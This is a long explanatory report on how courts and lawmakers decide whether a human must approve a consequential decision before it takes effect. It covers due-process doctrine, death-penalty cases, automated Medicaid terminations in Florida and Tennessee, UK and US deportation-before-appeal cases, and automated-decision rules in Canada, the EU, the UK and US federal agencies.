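The legal scholar Jerry Mashaw criticised the three factors soon after the ruling, in an article subtitled "Three Factors in Search of a Theory of Value". He argued that the Court valued procedure only for avoiding harmful mistakes and ignored the dignity people gain from being allowed to take part in decisions about them. He also doubted that judges had enough information to balance the factors well.

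### When money is an adequate remedy

American judges apply a related test when someone asks them to stop an act before a trial. Under *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), that person must show that she is likely to win, that she is likely to suffer *irreparable injury* in the meantime, that the balance of hardship favours her and that the order is in the public interest. Traditionally, an injury is irreparable if damages would not adequately remedy it. In *Sampson v. Murray* (1974), the Supreme Court overturned an order that had kept a federal employee in her job while she contested her dismissal, reasoning that a temporary loss of income is not normally irreparable.

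The law professor Douglas Laycock read more than 1,400 cases for "The Death of the Irreparable Injury Rule" (1990). He concluded that the rule almost never prevents someone who has won at trial from getting a court order instead of damages. He argued that, in practice, judges treat damages as adequate only if the winner can use them to replace exactly what she lost. A baker whose supplier fails to deliver flour can buy the same flour elsewhere. Nobody can buy a replacement for a particular house, a vote or a clean river, so damages for these are inadequate even if a court could put a price on them.

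This test is close to Goodin's distinction between money that serves the same ends and money that serves different ones. It is also easier for a judge to determine whether a substitute is for sale than whether the payment would leave the person as well off as before, as Nozick's standard requires.

Most serious adverse decisions cause irreparable injury by Laycock's test, so irreparability alone cannot identify the ones that need approval. Laycock thought the irreparable injury rule still had force before trial. A judge who has heard only part of the evidence may stop a defendant who is in the right, so she has to consider irreparable harm to both sides. The Supreme Court has refused to presume that deportation before an appeal is always irreparable. The rule has not disappeared after trial either, since in *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006) the Court listed irreparable injury among the things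 a patent owner must show to get a permanent injunction.

### Execution

Courts have given finality the most weight in death penalty cases. In *Woodson v. North Carolina* (1976), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made death the automatic sentence for first-degree murder. The plurality reasoned that, because death is final, it differs more from life in prison than a 100-year prison term differs from one of a year or two. They concluded that a death sentence must be more reliable than other sentences, and that whoever imposes it must consider the individual offender and the circumstances of the crime.

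In *Gardner v. Florida* (1977), the Court set aside a death sentence because the judge had relied on a report that he had not fully disclosed to the defence. In *Beck v. Alabama* (1980), it held that juries in capital cases must be able to convict of a lesser crime when the evidence supports it. Alabama had not allowed this, and the Court reasoned that a jury without that option might convict a defendant of a capital crime just to avoid setting him free.

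The case closest to a prior-approval requirement is *Ford v. Wainwright* (1986), in which the Court held that a state may not execute a prisoner who is insane. Florida's governor had appointed three psychiatrists, who interviewed Alvin Ford together for about half an hour. The governor then signed the death warrant without explanation. He had full authority and had taken expert advice, but the Court found the procedure inadequate, largely because Ford's lawyers had no proper chance to submit evidence or challenge the psychiatrists. In *Goldberg* too, an official's approval was not enough when the official had heard only one side.

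Courts have not always accepted the argument from finality. In *Murray v. Giarratano* (1989), the Court refused to make states provide lawyers to death row prisoners challenging their convictions after the ordinary appeals. Judges also have not extended all the death penalty safeguards to long prison sentences, although nobody can return those years either. The most likely reason is that a state can release a prisoner when it discovers a mistake and so prevent further loss, but it cannot correct a mistake after an execution.

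### Automated cuts to health coverage

Judges now apply the reasoning in the welfare cases to decisions that depend on computers. One recent case concerns Florida's part of Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for Americans on low incomes. The State of Florida's *Motion to Stay Injunction Pending Appeal* (2026) explains that one mainframe system has determined eligibility and generated termination notices for 35 years. During the pandemic, states kept people enrolled in exchange for extra federal money. This arrangement ended on 31 March 2023, and within three months Florida had told more than 182,000 people they were no longer eligible, according to the National Health Law Program's *Chianne D. et al v. Jason Weida, Middle District of Florida*.

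*Findings of Fact & Conclusions of Law* (U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, 2026) concerns people who lost coverage because the state found their income too high. Their notices did not give the income the state had used or the limit it had applied, so they could not tell whether the decision was right.

*Case Explainer* (Avery, DeBriere and colleagues, 2026) presents the evidence from the plaintiffs' side. Kimber Taylor and her newborn son were entitled to coverage regardless of her income, because the rules protect new mothers and babies. Her notice gave no reason for ending the coverage. When the state's call centre told her that she earned too much, she believed it and ran up medical bills. Another family learned only after hiring lawyers that the agency might have miscounted their household, and the agency later ended their one-year-old's coverage again because of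 the same error. A third family lost coverage by mistake at least four times in a year. It isn't always clear whether the computer or a member of staff made the mistake.

The Florida Health Justice Project's *FHJP Court Victory* (2026) reports that Florida argued the public is presumed to know the law and that people could get more information from the call centre. But Judge Marcia Morales Howard found that the call centre blocked 54% of calls and that waits often exceeded an hour. The state also said that the mistakes presented at trial were four cases out of four million. She replied that hearing how the state determined eligibility had convinced her there was a significant risk of error throughout. Her inference from the testimony is reasonable, but it does not establish the error rate, and the witnesses were among those most determined to get an answer.

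Her ruling in January barred Florida from ending people's coverage because of their income until its notices stated the decision, whom it affected and the reasons, including the household size, the income counted and the income limit. It did not require an official to approve each termination. The main safeguard is that people losing coverage can ask for a hearing if a figure is wrong, and they may know better than any official how many people live in their home. As with the month's notice for Child Benefit claimants, they have to do the checking themselves.

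The judge did not simply apply the three factors from *Mathews*. The State of Florida complained in its *States Initial Brief* (2026) that she had misapplied *Goldberg* and followed other courts' rulings based on *Mathews*. It wanted the test from a 1950 case, *Mullane v. Central Hanover Bank*, which requires notice reasonably calculated to inform people and let them object. The Florida Health Justice Project replied in its *Answer Brief* (2026) that she had used that test, as clarified by *Goldberg*. The appeals court upheld her ruling on 4 November 2026.

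Venkatasubban (2026) reported in *Florida said it couldn't fix confusing Medicaid notices* that the state fixed the notices within months of the court's order, after saying it could not. This is a reason for caution about the third factor in *Mathews*, because courts often rely on the government's own account of how burdensome a safeguard would be.

Florida also had to tell people who had lost coverage how to get their past medical bills paid if the termination was a mistake. Paying those bills could compensate for a loss like Taylor's, but it would not help someone who had gone without treatment because she thought she was uninsured.

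In its *Memorandum Opinion* (2024), the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee found that programming errors and design defects in the state's eligibility system had kept it from consistently checking every category under which a person might qualify for Medicaid. The notices still told people that the state had considered every category. WPLN, a Nashville radio station, reported that around 25 states used similar programs from the same consulting firm, Deloitte, and had the same kinds of problems.

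Tennessee also refused hearings to people who did not raise what it called a valid factual dispute. The court held that this policy was unlawful because those people were entitled to hearings. When the state tells people that it checked every category, they can hardly identify the one that the software skipped, so later review would have missed many of these mistakes. Prior approval might have missed them too. The state had the missing information, but not always in the eligibility system, so an official would sometimes have had to look elsewhere for it.

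## Rulings and records on deportation before appeal

When an appeal against deportation has suspensive effect, the person stays in the country until a judge has decided it. Otherwise officials can deport her first and leave her to continue the case from abroad. The removal may damage her appeal before it is heard, so a wrongful deportation can be harder to correct than a wrongful benefit cut, even though a judge can still quash the order. By the time of the hearing, she may have lost touch with her lawyer or have no way to appear before the judge. If her case rests on her children's need for her, she may also have spent a year away from them.

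If an agency estimated the share of mistakes that later review reaches (*a* in the inequality) from appeals people bring before deportation, it would probably overestimate that share for people it had already deported.

Officials made the deportation decisions in the main British and American cases, and the judges did not attribute those decisions to software. The cases are still relevant to automated action because an official had already approved the removal, and the dispute was about what else had to happen before it was carried out.

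### When an appeal must stop the removal

The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg decides whether an appeal must halt a deportation largely by what might happen to the person after removal. In *Čonka v Belgium* (2002), police in Ghent had asked a Slovak Roma family to come to the station to complete their asylum paperwork. Police detained them there, and within days Belgium flew them to Slovakia with about 70 other people. The family could have made an urgent request to Belgium's highest administrative court, but the request alone would not have stopped the flight. Belgium said that in practice officials waited for that court's answer. The Strasbourg court held that this was not enough because nothing obliged them to wait and the effects of a mistake might be irreversible.

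*De Souza Ribeiro v France* (2012) concerned a Brazilian who had lived in French Guiana since childhood. Police stopped him at a road check, and officials ordered his removal the same day. The next afternoon he asked a court to suspend the order. Officials deported him about fifty minutes later, and the court dismissed his request as pointless because he was already gone. He came back illegally within months. The same court later ruled that the order was unlawful, and he eventually received a residence permit.

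The Strasbourg judges found that France had denied him an effective remedy, but they did not require every appeal to suspend removal. Someone with an arguable fear of torture or death must be able to stay until a court has examined the claim. An appeal based on family life need not suspend removal automatically, but an independent body must have a real chance to review it before the person is removed. In *Kiarie and Byndloss*, the UK Supreme Court read the European rulings the same way. It held that the challenge must be effective, and that whether this requires suspension depends on the circumstances.

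A year apart from a small child is also irreversible, so where the Strasbourg court draws the line depends on how grave the harm is as well as whether it can be undone.

Britain still relies partly on the kind of practice that Belgium described. In a letter of October 2025, published by UK Parliament, the government said that as a matter of policy the Home Secretary would not usually remove someone who is waiting for permission to seek judicial review. If she tried to, the person could ask a court for an injunction. This safeguard is much weaker for anyone without a lawyer who can act within hours.

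### Removal unless the harm is irreversible

In 2013 Theresa May, then Home Secretary, promised her party that foreign criminals would be deported before their appeals where there was "no risk of serious and irreversible harm" (quoted in Khan, 2017, *Case Comment*). Parliament enacted this promise as section 94B of the Nationality, Immigration and Asylum Act 2002, which came into force in July 2014. The section was an unusually direct attempt to use irreversibility to decide whether a check comes before or after an action.

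The UK Supreme Court's *Kiarie v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2017) concerned the Home Secretary's power under section 94B to certify a person's human rights claim if removing him while his appeal was pending would not breach the Human Rights Act. One ground for certification was that he would not face "a real risk of serious irreversible harm" before the appeal ended. Once certified, he could appeal only after leaving the UK, which is called an *out-of-country appeal*. A separate power already covered clearly unfounded claims, so the people certified under section 94B had an arguable case.

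Kevin Kiarie, a Kenyan, had come to Britain at the age of three and was 23 at the time of the ruling. Courtney Byndloss, a Jamaican aged 36, had a wife and four children in Britain, as well as three or four other children there. Both had been convicted of serious drug offences. In October 2014 the Home Secretary ordered their deportation and certified their claims that deportation would breach their right to family and private life. They had no right of appeal against the certificates, so they sought judicial review. They lost in the Court of Appeal, but the Supreme Court unanimously quashed the certificates.

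Lord Wilson wrote for four of the five judges, and the UK Supreme Court's *Press Summary* (2017) sets out his steps. Parliament had given foreign criminals a right of appeal, and the public interest in that right being effective outweighed the public interest in removing them before they used it. Removal was likely to weaken the substance of an arguable appeal, but he did not decide the case on that. He asked whether it would obstruct the men in presenting their appeals, and found that it would in several ways:

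- A lawyer in Britain and a client abroad would find it very hard to exchange advice and instructions, if the client could get a lawyer at all.
- The tribunal would need to judge whether the man had reformed and how close he was to his family, which was likely to depend on hearing from him directly.
- Evidence by video might be good enough, but the money and arrangements it required put it almost out of reach, and the Ministry of Justice had not provided the facilities.

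The Home Secretary had therefore failed to show that deporting the men before their appeals struck a fair balance between their rights and the public interest. Lord Wilson also held that a court reviewing a certificate must weigh that balance itself, and may need to hear evidence and find facts, instead of asking only whether the Home Secretary had been reasonable.

Lord Carnwath agreed with the result for narrower reasons. He doubted that these appeals would often depend on the appellant's own testimony about whether he had reformed. But he thought it wrong in principle for the Home Secretary, as the opposing party, to dictate how the appellant ran his case or what evidence he used. Before certifying a claim, she had to be able to satisfy herself that the necessary facilities could and would be available. His principle applies well beyond deportation. Tennessee, for example, had also restricted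 its opponents' cases when it refused Medicaid hearings to people who could not point to a factual mistake.

The certificates failed because the appeal that was supposed to make removal reversible might not work once the man had been removed. Although the wording about irreversible harm drew attention to what might happen to him in Kenya or Jamaica, neither judge needed to find that anything terrible would happen there.

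### Seventy-two appeals and no successes

*Supreme Court finds that "deport first, appeal later" power results in unfairness* (Markus, 2017) reports that the Home Secretary issued 1,175 certificates to foreign offenders between 28 July 2014 and the end of 2016. By then, 72 of them (about 6%) had filed appeals from abroad, and none of those appeals had succeeded by 13 February 2017. Markus was one of Mr Kiarie's barristers, but the figures come from the case itself.

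*Supreme Court rules against the Home Secretary on ‘Deport First, Appeal Later’*, by the barristers' chambers No5, plausibly attributes both the small number of appeals and their failure to the difficulty of appealing from abroad, but the figures do not establish this. Some of the 1,175 people with certificates, like the two men in the case, had not left, and others may have left too recently to have filed. Some may have decided that they would lose wherever they appealed from, since the law required "very compelling" circumstances to resist deportation. 1MCB's *Kiarie Byndloss v SSHD* also notes that a few of the 72 appeals may still have been undecided.

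The record lacks a figure for how often similar offenders won when they appealed from inside Britain. If judges had decided all 72 cases independently and the true chance of success was 4%, the chance of no wins would still be about one in twenty. If the true chance of success was 10%, it would be roughly one in 2,000. So the record would be strong evidence of damage to the appeals if comparable appeals at home succeeded one time in ten, but weak evidence if they succeeded one time in fifty. The comparison is hard to make even now. When an MP asked how many deportation appeals had succeeded on human rights grounds since July 2024, the minister Norris (2025), in *Deportation*, replied that the Home Office did not hold the data centrally in a form it could report.

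The absence of successful appeals also does not show that the Home Office deported the right people. If hardly anyone can appeal effectively, few appeals will succeed whether the system is accurate or careless.

### Appeals by video link

Section 94B survived the ruling, although Markus had found it hard to see how it could. It survived because the government took up Lord Wilson's suggestion that evidence by video might be enough. The First-tier Tribunal (IAC)'s guidance *Witnesses giving evidence from abroad* (2022) recorded that the Home Secretary would either help people with certified claims to give evidence from outside the country or facilitate their return for the appeal.

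The Home Office suspended new certificates in 2017 and resumed issuing them on 5 June 2023. Its *Certification under section 94B of the Nationality, Immigration and Asylum Act 2002* (2023) told staff they could certify claims where a video link was in place. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, reproduced in EIN's *Home Secretary updates Home Affairs Committee* (2023), Suella Braverman, then Home Secretary, wrote that officials had provided video for more than 30 hearings for people deported before the suspension, and that the tribunal had found the links effective. The country a person is deported to must also be willing to let them give evidence from its territory, so the scheme has grown a few countries at a time.

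EIN's *Government plans immediate deportation of foreign convicts* (2025) reports the largest extension, in August 2025, from 8 countries to 23. The new list includes Kenya but not Jamaica, so under it a man in Mr Kiarie's position could now face removal before his appeal, but a man in Mr Byndloss's position could not. In May 2026 the Home Office again changed the groups whose claims staff may certify, according to the update log of UK Visas and Immigration's *Immigration Act 2014*.

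The government argues that waiting for appeals causes harm. Yvette Cooper, Home Secretary at the time of the extension, complained that foreign criminals were staying for months or years while their appeals dragged on. EIN mentions a Zambian who received five deportation decisions from 1998 onwards and used appeals and reconsiderations to remain until the Court of Appeal dismissed his challenge in 2025. An offender who commits another serious crime during such a delay does irreversible harm. *Foreign criminals to face immediate deportation*, a government announcement of the same month, also cites savings to taxpayers from getting foreign offenders out of prison, but it concerned a separate plan to deport them soon after sentencing.

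Both benefits depend on how many of these people would have lost their appeals. If a man's appeal would have succeeded, the public benefits only from his absence until he wins, and deporting him separates him from his family.

The video link solves only some of the difficulties Lord Wilson described. Markus points out that some professional evidence may be impossible to obtain after removal, such as an assessment of the man's risk of reoffending or of his relationship with his children. A social worker cannot observe a father with his son if they live on different continents. In the 2018 case *AJ (Nigeria)*, the Upper Tribunal told judges to check for such problems by asking in turn about legal advice, professional evidence, the need for live testimony and whether video would be satisfactory. These questions let a judge stop an unfair appeal, but the judge asks them after the person has been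 removed.

There seems to be no published count of how many people have appealed from abroad since the 2023 restart, or how many have won. According to a government answer in Parallel Parliament's *Offenders*, more than 8,700 foreign offenders left between the July 2024 election and January 2026, up 32% on the previous 19 months. That total includes voluntary returns, which the government could not separate from deportations, so it doesn't measure the effect of section 94B. Tribunal judges' approval of the video links is more relevant, but an appeal can lose its best evidence even if the link works perfectly.

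### Making the appeal faster

The government could also reduce delay by keeping people in the country and deciding their appeals sooner. Much of the UK Parliament's *Immigration and Asylum Bill* takes this approach. It would move most immigration appeals from the First-tier Tribunal, where judges decide them, to a new Independent Immigration Appeals Authority. The Bill reached the House of Lords on 18 November 2026, according to the Home Office's *Immigration and Asylum Bill Explanatory Notes* (2026). The House of Lords' *Order Paper for 6 January 2027* lists its second reading, the first full debate there.

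Bell's *The Immigration and Asylum Bill (Part 1)* puts the backlog at more than 120,000 asylum appellants in June 2026, with an average wait of 61 weeks. A father appealing from abroad who waited that long would miss more than a year of his children's lives even if he won. Quicker decisions would therefore help people the government has wrongly removed, as well as the government when it is right.

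In its impact assessment of 30 June, *Immigration and Asylum Bill* (2026), the Home Office expects the new appeals body to recruit more widely and decide more cases. It also makes a fiscal case for speed, citing the £4 billion spent on asylum support in 2024–25. It reports that 86% of people who raised rights-based claims while detained for removal in the first nine months of 2022 were released. These were immigration offenders, not foreign criminals, and their release does not show that their claims were false. The Home Office rates the overall effect of the appeals reform as uncertain because it has not finished planning how the new body will work.

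Critics doubt that the new decision-makers would be as good or as independent. Bell, a legal academic at Oxford, says that most cases would go to "executive adjudicators" who need no legal background. She thinks that hurried recruitment could produce bad decisions and move the backlog to the Upper Tribunal, which would hear appeals from the new authority on points of law. The Home Secretary, who is the opposing party in the appeals, would choose the authority's first four senior officials and could attach conditions to its funding. The law reform charity JUSTICE predicts in *Immigration and Asylum Bill* that the backlog would grow. The government replies that magistrates and parole board members make important decisions without law degrees, and the Bill requires ministers to respect the authority's independence. These predictions can't be tested until the authority has decided some cases.

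UK Parliament's *Immigration and Asylum Bill, As Amended (Amendment Paper)* (2026) contains a government proposal that would let officials give five working days' notice of removal while a person's last appeal was still running. Once she had lost and received her departure details, they could remove her without a further notice period, which would leave less time to correct mistakes. The appeal would suspend her removal, so she would have much stronger protection than section 94B offers, provided that the adjudicator decided the appeal correctly.

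### Bringing people back to the United States

Before 1996, an appeal to the American courts usually stopped a deportation automatically, but the court could no longer hear the case once the person left. In 1996, Congress ended the automatic pause and allowed cases to continue after deportation. In *Nken v. Holder* (2009), a man from Cameroon asked to stay while a court considered his case, and the Supreme Court held that judges should apply the ordinary test for such requests, which includes irreparable injury. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that removal is a serious burden but "not categorically irreparable", because people could continue their cases from abroad, and those who won could return and regain their former immigration status.

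The Supreme Court judged removal to be reversible by relying on the government's brief, which said that deported people could return. The government was the party seeking removal, and the Court had no record of how many people had actually returned. Immigrant advocates then sued for the records behind the claim. In April 2012 the Solicitor General's office wrote to the Court that it was not confident the process for returning people had been as reliable as the brief suggested. By then the immigration authorities had issued a directive on helping people come back, but it did not promise to pay for their flights.

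In 2019 an immigration judge barred the government from sending Kilmar Abrego Garcia to El Salvador, where a gang had threatened him. On 15 March 2025 officials flew him there, and El Salvador put him in a high-security prison. An immigration official called the removal an administrative error. The official said that Abrego Garcia had been an alternate for the flight and moved up the list as others dropped off, and that nothing on the passenger list showed that he must not be removed. A person had agreed to the removal without knowing it was barred, much like the Southampton assessor who missed the note on Mr X's file.

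In April the Supreme Court upheld an order that the government "facilitate" his release, while telling the trial judge to respect the executive's role in foreign affairs. The administration said it had no power over a prisoner in another country. It brought him back on 6 June, after nearly twelve weeks, to face charges of smuggling migrants. His return shows that the two governments could arrange it and that they, rather than the court, determined the date.

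In *A.A.R.P. v. Trump* (May 2025), the government gave Venezuelans about 24 hours' notice of removal under a 1798 wartime law and did not explain how to object. The Court found this inadequate, and it gave particular weight to the detainees' interests because the government had said elsewhere that it could not bring back a man deported by mistake to a Salvadoran prison. This is nearly the opposite of what the Court had assumed in *Nken*, which it did not overrule.

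Another dispute concerned people whom the government sent to countries other than their own. One Guatemalan man, known in court as O.C.G., had won protection from return to Guatemala. Officials sent him to Mexico, where he said kidnappers had previously held and raped him, and Mexico sent him on to Guatemala. The government first told the court that he had said he was not afraid of Mexico. It withdrew that claim, which came from a note in a case-tracking program, because it could not find an officer to confirm the conversation. He returned to the United States in June 2025 after a judge's order. The Supreme Court let the wider policy continue that month during the litigation, but an appeals panel unanimously struck it down in September 2026, as ABC News' *Appeals court rejects swift deportation of immigrants to third countries* (2026) reported.

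*Expedited removal* leaves the least room for correction, because an immigration officer can order someone's removal without a hearing before an immigration judge. The government long used it mainly near the border, for people who had arrived recently. In January 2025 the government extended it nationwide to people who had entered unlawfully and could not show that they had been in the country for two years. Judge Jia Cobb blocked the extension in August 2025, reasoning that such a hurried process would inevitably remove some people by mistake. In November an appeals court left most of her order in place while it considered the case.

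Someone who has lived in the country for five years may well not be carrying proof of it when officers stop her, and she could be deported before a relative finds her lease or pay slips. The regulations already require a supervisor to review and approve every expedited removal order before it becomes final. But the supervisor gets the case from the officer and is no more likely than the officer to have those documents.

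## Laws that require a human decision when the effects are severe

In the deportation cases, judges looked at one removal at a time, usually after officials had decided to go ahead. A general rule about automated decisions has to work earlier, because an agency needs to know before it switches the software on whether a person must decide each case. Most lawmakers base the rule on either the severity of the effect on a person or a list of sensitive fields such as welfare and policing. Canada's federal government also asks its departments whether the effect is reversible.

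A family that rents its home and depends on housing benefit could lose that benefit after software compares its claim with other records, marks the family as no longer eligible, and proposes to stop the payments. Some rules require an official to decide before the money stops. Others only let the family contest the decision afterwards, and sometimes no rule about automated decisions applies.

### Canada's questionnaire

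The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers software that federal departments use to make decisions affecting people's rights and interests, or to help officials make them. It is an internal instruction, not an Act of Parliament. Before using the software, a department must fill in a questionnaire, publish the results and meet the requirements for the level that matches its score.

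The current version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, dated May 2026, has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points. They cover the project, system, algorithm, type of decision, impact and data. Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover how the department manages those risks, for example by consulting outsiders or keeping an audit trail. If the department earns at least 80% of those 77 points, its risk score drops by 15%. The impact level depends on the final score as a percentage of the maximum.

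| Level | Score | Typical effects in the 2023 directive | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Reversible and brief | Software may decide alone |
| II | 26–50% | Likely reversible and short-term | Software may decide alone |
| III | 51–75% | Sometimes difficult to reverse, and ongoing | A person must make the final decision |
| IV | 76–100% | Irreversible and perpetual | A person must make the final decision |

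A person must therefore act before the effect at Levels III and IV, but may act after it at Levels I and II. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a consultation draft, kept this division. Under the draft, people would help with quality assurance and be able to override the system at Levels I and II, and would review its recommendations for accuracy at Levels III and IV. The draft also kept a separate approval for the system as a whole, which at Level IV must come from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers.

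An earlier version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* distinguished impact levels by reversibility and duration, with very high impacts being "irreversible and perpetual". The 2024 draft kept that phrase for Level IV but added context and data beside it. In the current version, which drops the phrase, levels "also vary" with duration and reversibility, as well as with the context and the risk attached to the data.

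The new wording gives reversibility a smaller role, but it describes the scoring more accurately. In the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025), one question asks whether the effects are reversible, likely reversible, difficult to reverse or irreversible, and the next asks how long they could last. These are two of the 20 questions about impact, which together are worth at most 52 points, compared with 55 for the questions about data. A system with the worst answer to all 20 would score 31%, which is Level II, and adding all 8 points for the type of decision would raise that only to 36%. Software could therefore do permanent harm to people's rights, health and income and still be allowed to make decisions without human involvement, unless it scored about 26 more points elsewhere.

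Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, completed on an older version of the questionnaire, describe a model the department wanted for sorting recalculations of unemployment insurance claims, so that it could close those that would not change the benefit. The department reported that the model identified such claims correctly 90% of the time, and that the worst mistake would be to close one that should have led to a higher payment. It answered that the effects were reversible and brief, and each answer scored one point. It justified both answers by saying that the model would reduce a backlog, which has no bearing on either.

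The system scored 30 points, which placed it at Level I. Eighteen of those points came from questions about data, including four because the model connects to other IT systems. Staff make random checks and will recalculate for a claimant who enquires, but someone who doesn't know she is underpaid is unlikely to enquire.

Two other features of the scoring make a human decision less likely to be required. A department that does not know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score, so if it does not know whether an effect is reversible, it must record it as reversible. The discount for good management can also lower a system's level. A risk score of 95 is 56% of the maximum, or Level III, but a 15% discount reduces it to 81, or 48%, and a person no longer has to make the decision. Some of the measures that earn the discount prevent harm, such as a working route of appeal,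 but others, such as recording which version of the software made a decision, mainly help people investigate harm later.

The team that runs the assessment calls it a work in progress (Kaye, 2024, *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved*). It also covers less than its questions suggest. The assessment applies to about 97 federal institutions, but not to the Canada Revenue Agency, and it excludes software that only applies clear legal criteria, such as a minimum age (Government of Canada, *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*).

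### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

*Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), summarises Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) as a right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal effects on someone or "similarly significantly affects" them. Joint guidelines from European data protection authorities give the denial of housing benefit as an example of a legal effect, so a family denied it by a solely automated decision would be covered without having to prove that it might be evicted. For non-legal effects, the guidelines' criteria include whether the impact is prolonged or permanent, but an effect can be significant without lasting.

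The article works as a prior-approval rule with three exceptions. Software may decide alone if the decision is necessary for a contract, if the person has explicitly consented, or if EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards. Under the first two exceptions, the person can ask for human intervention and contest the decision, usually after it has taken effect. The third exception matters most for public benefits. A country can pass a law that allows automated decisions on housing benefit. Some such laws let software grant claims but not refuse them. Without a law that allows the automated decision, an official must take a meaningful part in it before the payments stop.

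Several regulators have tried to define meaningful human involvement in a decision. Spain's data protection authority recommends examining the person's authority, competence, diligence and independence, among other things. The EU's data protection supervisor, EDPS (2025), defines meaningful oversight as active involvement that improves the system's decisions, rather than a formality.

An agency can get around this rule by claiming that its software only advises. *When is a decision automated?*, an article on fundamental rights, observes that governments regularly defend their systems this way. It points to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a system's risk assessments harmed families although the system did not make the final decisions.

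The Court of Justice of the European Union closed part of this gap in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. A bank refused a loan to someone with a poor score, and the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA replied that the bank had made the decision. But the bank did not know how SCHUFA calculated the score, so if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the applicant would have had no way to get a proper explanation.

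The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score nearly always led a bank to refuse a loan. The Court also confirmed that Article 22 is a prohibition, so it protects people even if they don't invoke it.

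Suppose the housing software gives each family a fraud score, and officials almost always stop the benefit when the score is high. The SCHUFA ruling concerned contracts, but its reasoning seems to apply here too, and the score would then need its own legal basis. The ruling is less clear about how often officials must depart from the scores before the scores no longer count as decisions. An official who examines every file carefully might still agree with an accurate score nearly every time.

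In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of the conditions under which solely automated decisions are allowed. The new text would also clarify that a company can treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. This would affect a bank's customers more than the family, because a benefits office relies on legislation and has no contract with claimants.

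### Britain's safeguards after the decision

Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it. Since February 2026, an organisation has generally been free to let software alone make decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, as long as it provides safeguards. It must give the person information about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.

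All of these can come after the benefit has stopped. The Act does not require a council to keep paying while it considers the challenge, and under the ICO's draft guidance the council could take a month to reply. Similarly, according to an older ICO text on AI, solely automated systems require human intervention only case by case. Only the families who ask for human intervention get it, which would leave out someone as ill as Mr X.

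The Act is stricter about sensitive data, such as health data. Software may make a significant decision from such data only if the person gives explicit consent, or if there is a substantial public interest and the decision is either necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law. The notice that triggered Mr X's suspension concerned a disability benefit, so it may well have counted as health data. Because the stricter rule depends on the type of data used and not on what the family could lose, a family with a disabled child could have more protection than a family due to be evicted next week.

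The 2025 Act changed less for benefits than it may seem, because the old Article 22 already allowed automated decisions authorised by law, and a 1998 Act lets computers make many benefit decisions on a minister's behalf, although councils decide housing benefit. Under the old rules, a claimant's main protection was already the right to ask for a fresh decision within a month. The 2025 Act mostly widened the range of decisions that software may make alone. It also lets ministers specify what counts as meaningful human involvement and add to the safeguards, so they could tighten the rules for benefits without a new Act.

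### Listed uses in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to their purpose. Its list of high-risk uses includes systems that public authorities use to decide whether someone is eligible for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce or withdraw them. This covers housing benefit software. The Act's preamble recognises that AI can cause immaterial harm, including psychological harm, but the authority running the software does not have to establish how serious or lasting the harm to a particular family would be.

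When the European Commission considers adding a use to the list, it must take into account how easily someone could correct or reverse the outcome. It may not treat damage to health, safety or fundamental rights as easily reversible. In effect, the Act uses irreversibility to choose which fields to list, then applies the same duties to every system in them.

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, recognise the temptation to trust it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. A separate article requires whoever uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority.

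For most listed uses, these provisions do not require prior approval. Letting an official reverse a decision after payments have stopped satisfies the wording about reversing an output, even if the recipient is already late on rent. The only exception is software that identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Nobody may act on such an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although EU or national lawmakers can waive this for police, border and asylum work if they consider the requirement disproportionate.

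Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, argues that both laws neglect the quality of human oversight and its place in an organisation. This criticism applies especially to Article 14 of the AI Act, which gives the overseer several powers but does not specify when she must use them.

These duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament approved a delay on 16 June 2026, after industry pressure and doubts that guidance would be ready in time, according to Morgan Lewis' *EU Approves Delays and Other Amendments to Certain EU AI Act Obligations* (2026). The delay is now law as the European Union's *Règlement 2026/1744* (2026). Duties for the listed uses now start on 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026. Public authorities have until August 2030 to make older systems comply, unless the design changes significantly before then.

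### High-impact AI in US federal agencies

The White House budget office set out the American rules in memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025. AI is *high-impact* if its output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on things such as civil rights, safety, or access to housing and important government services. It can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees it, so an agency cannot avoid the rules just by having someone sign off on the output.

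Agencies had a year to put minimum practices in place for such systems. They must test a system before using it, assess its impact, monitor it and train the people who operate it. They must also provide human oversight suited to the use and, where feasible, a fail-safe that limits serious harm. People affected should have access to timely human review and a chance to appeal. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement for a particular system, for instance if meeting it would increase the risk to safety.

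The memorandum leaves each agency to decide what oversight is suitable. An agency might require an official to sign every termination, or it might decide that monthly sampling is enough. The memorandum has no separate test for whether the harm is permanent, and the only check it mentions for individual cases is an appeal after the decision.

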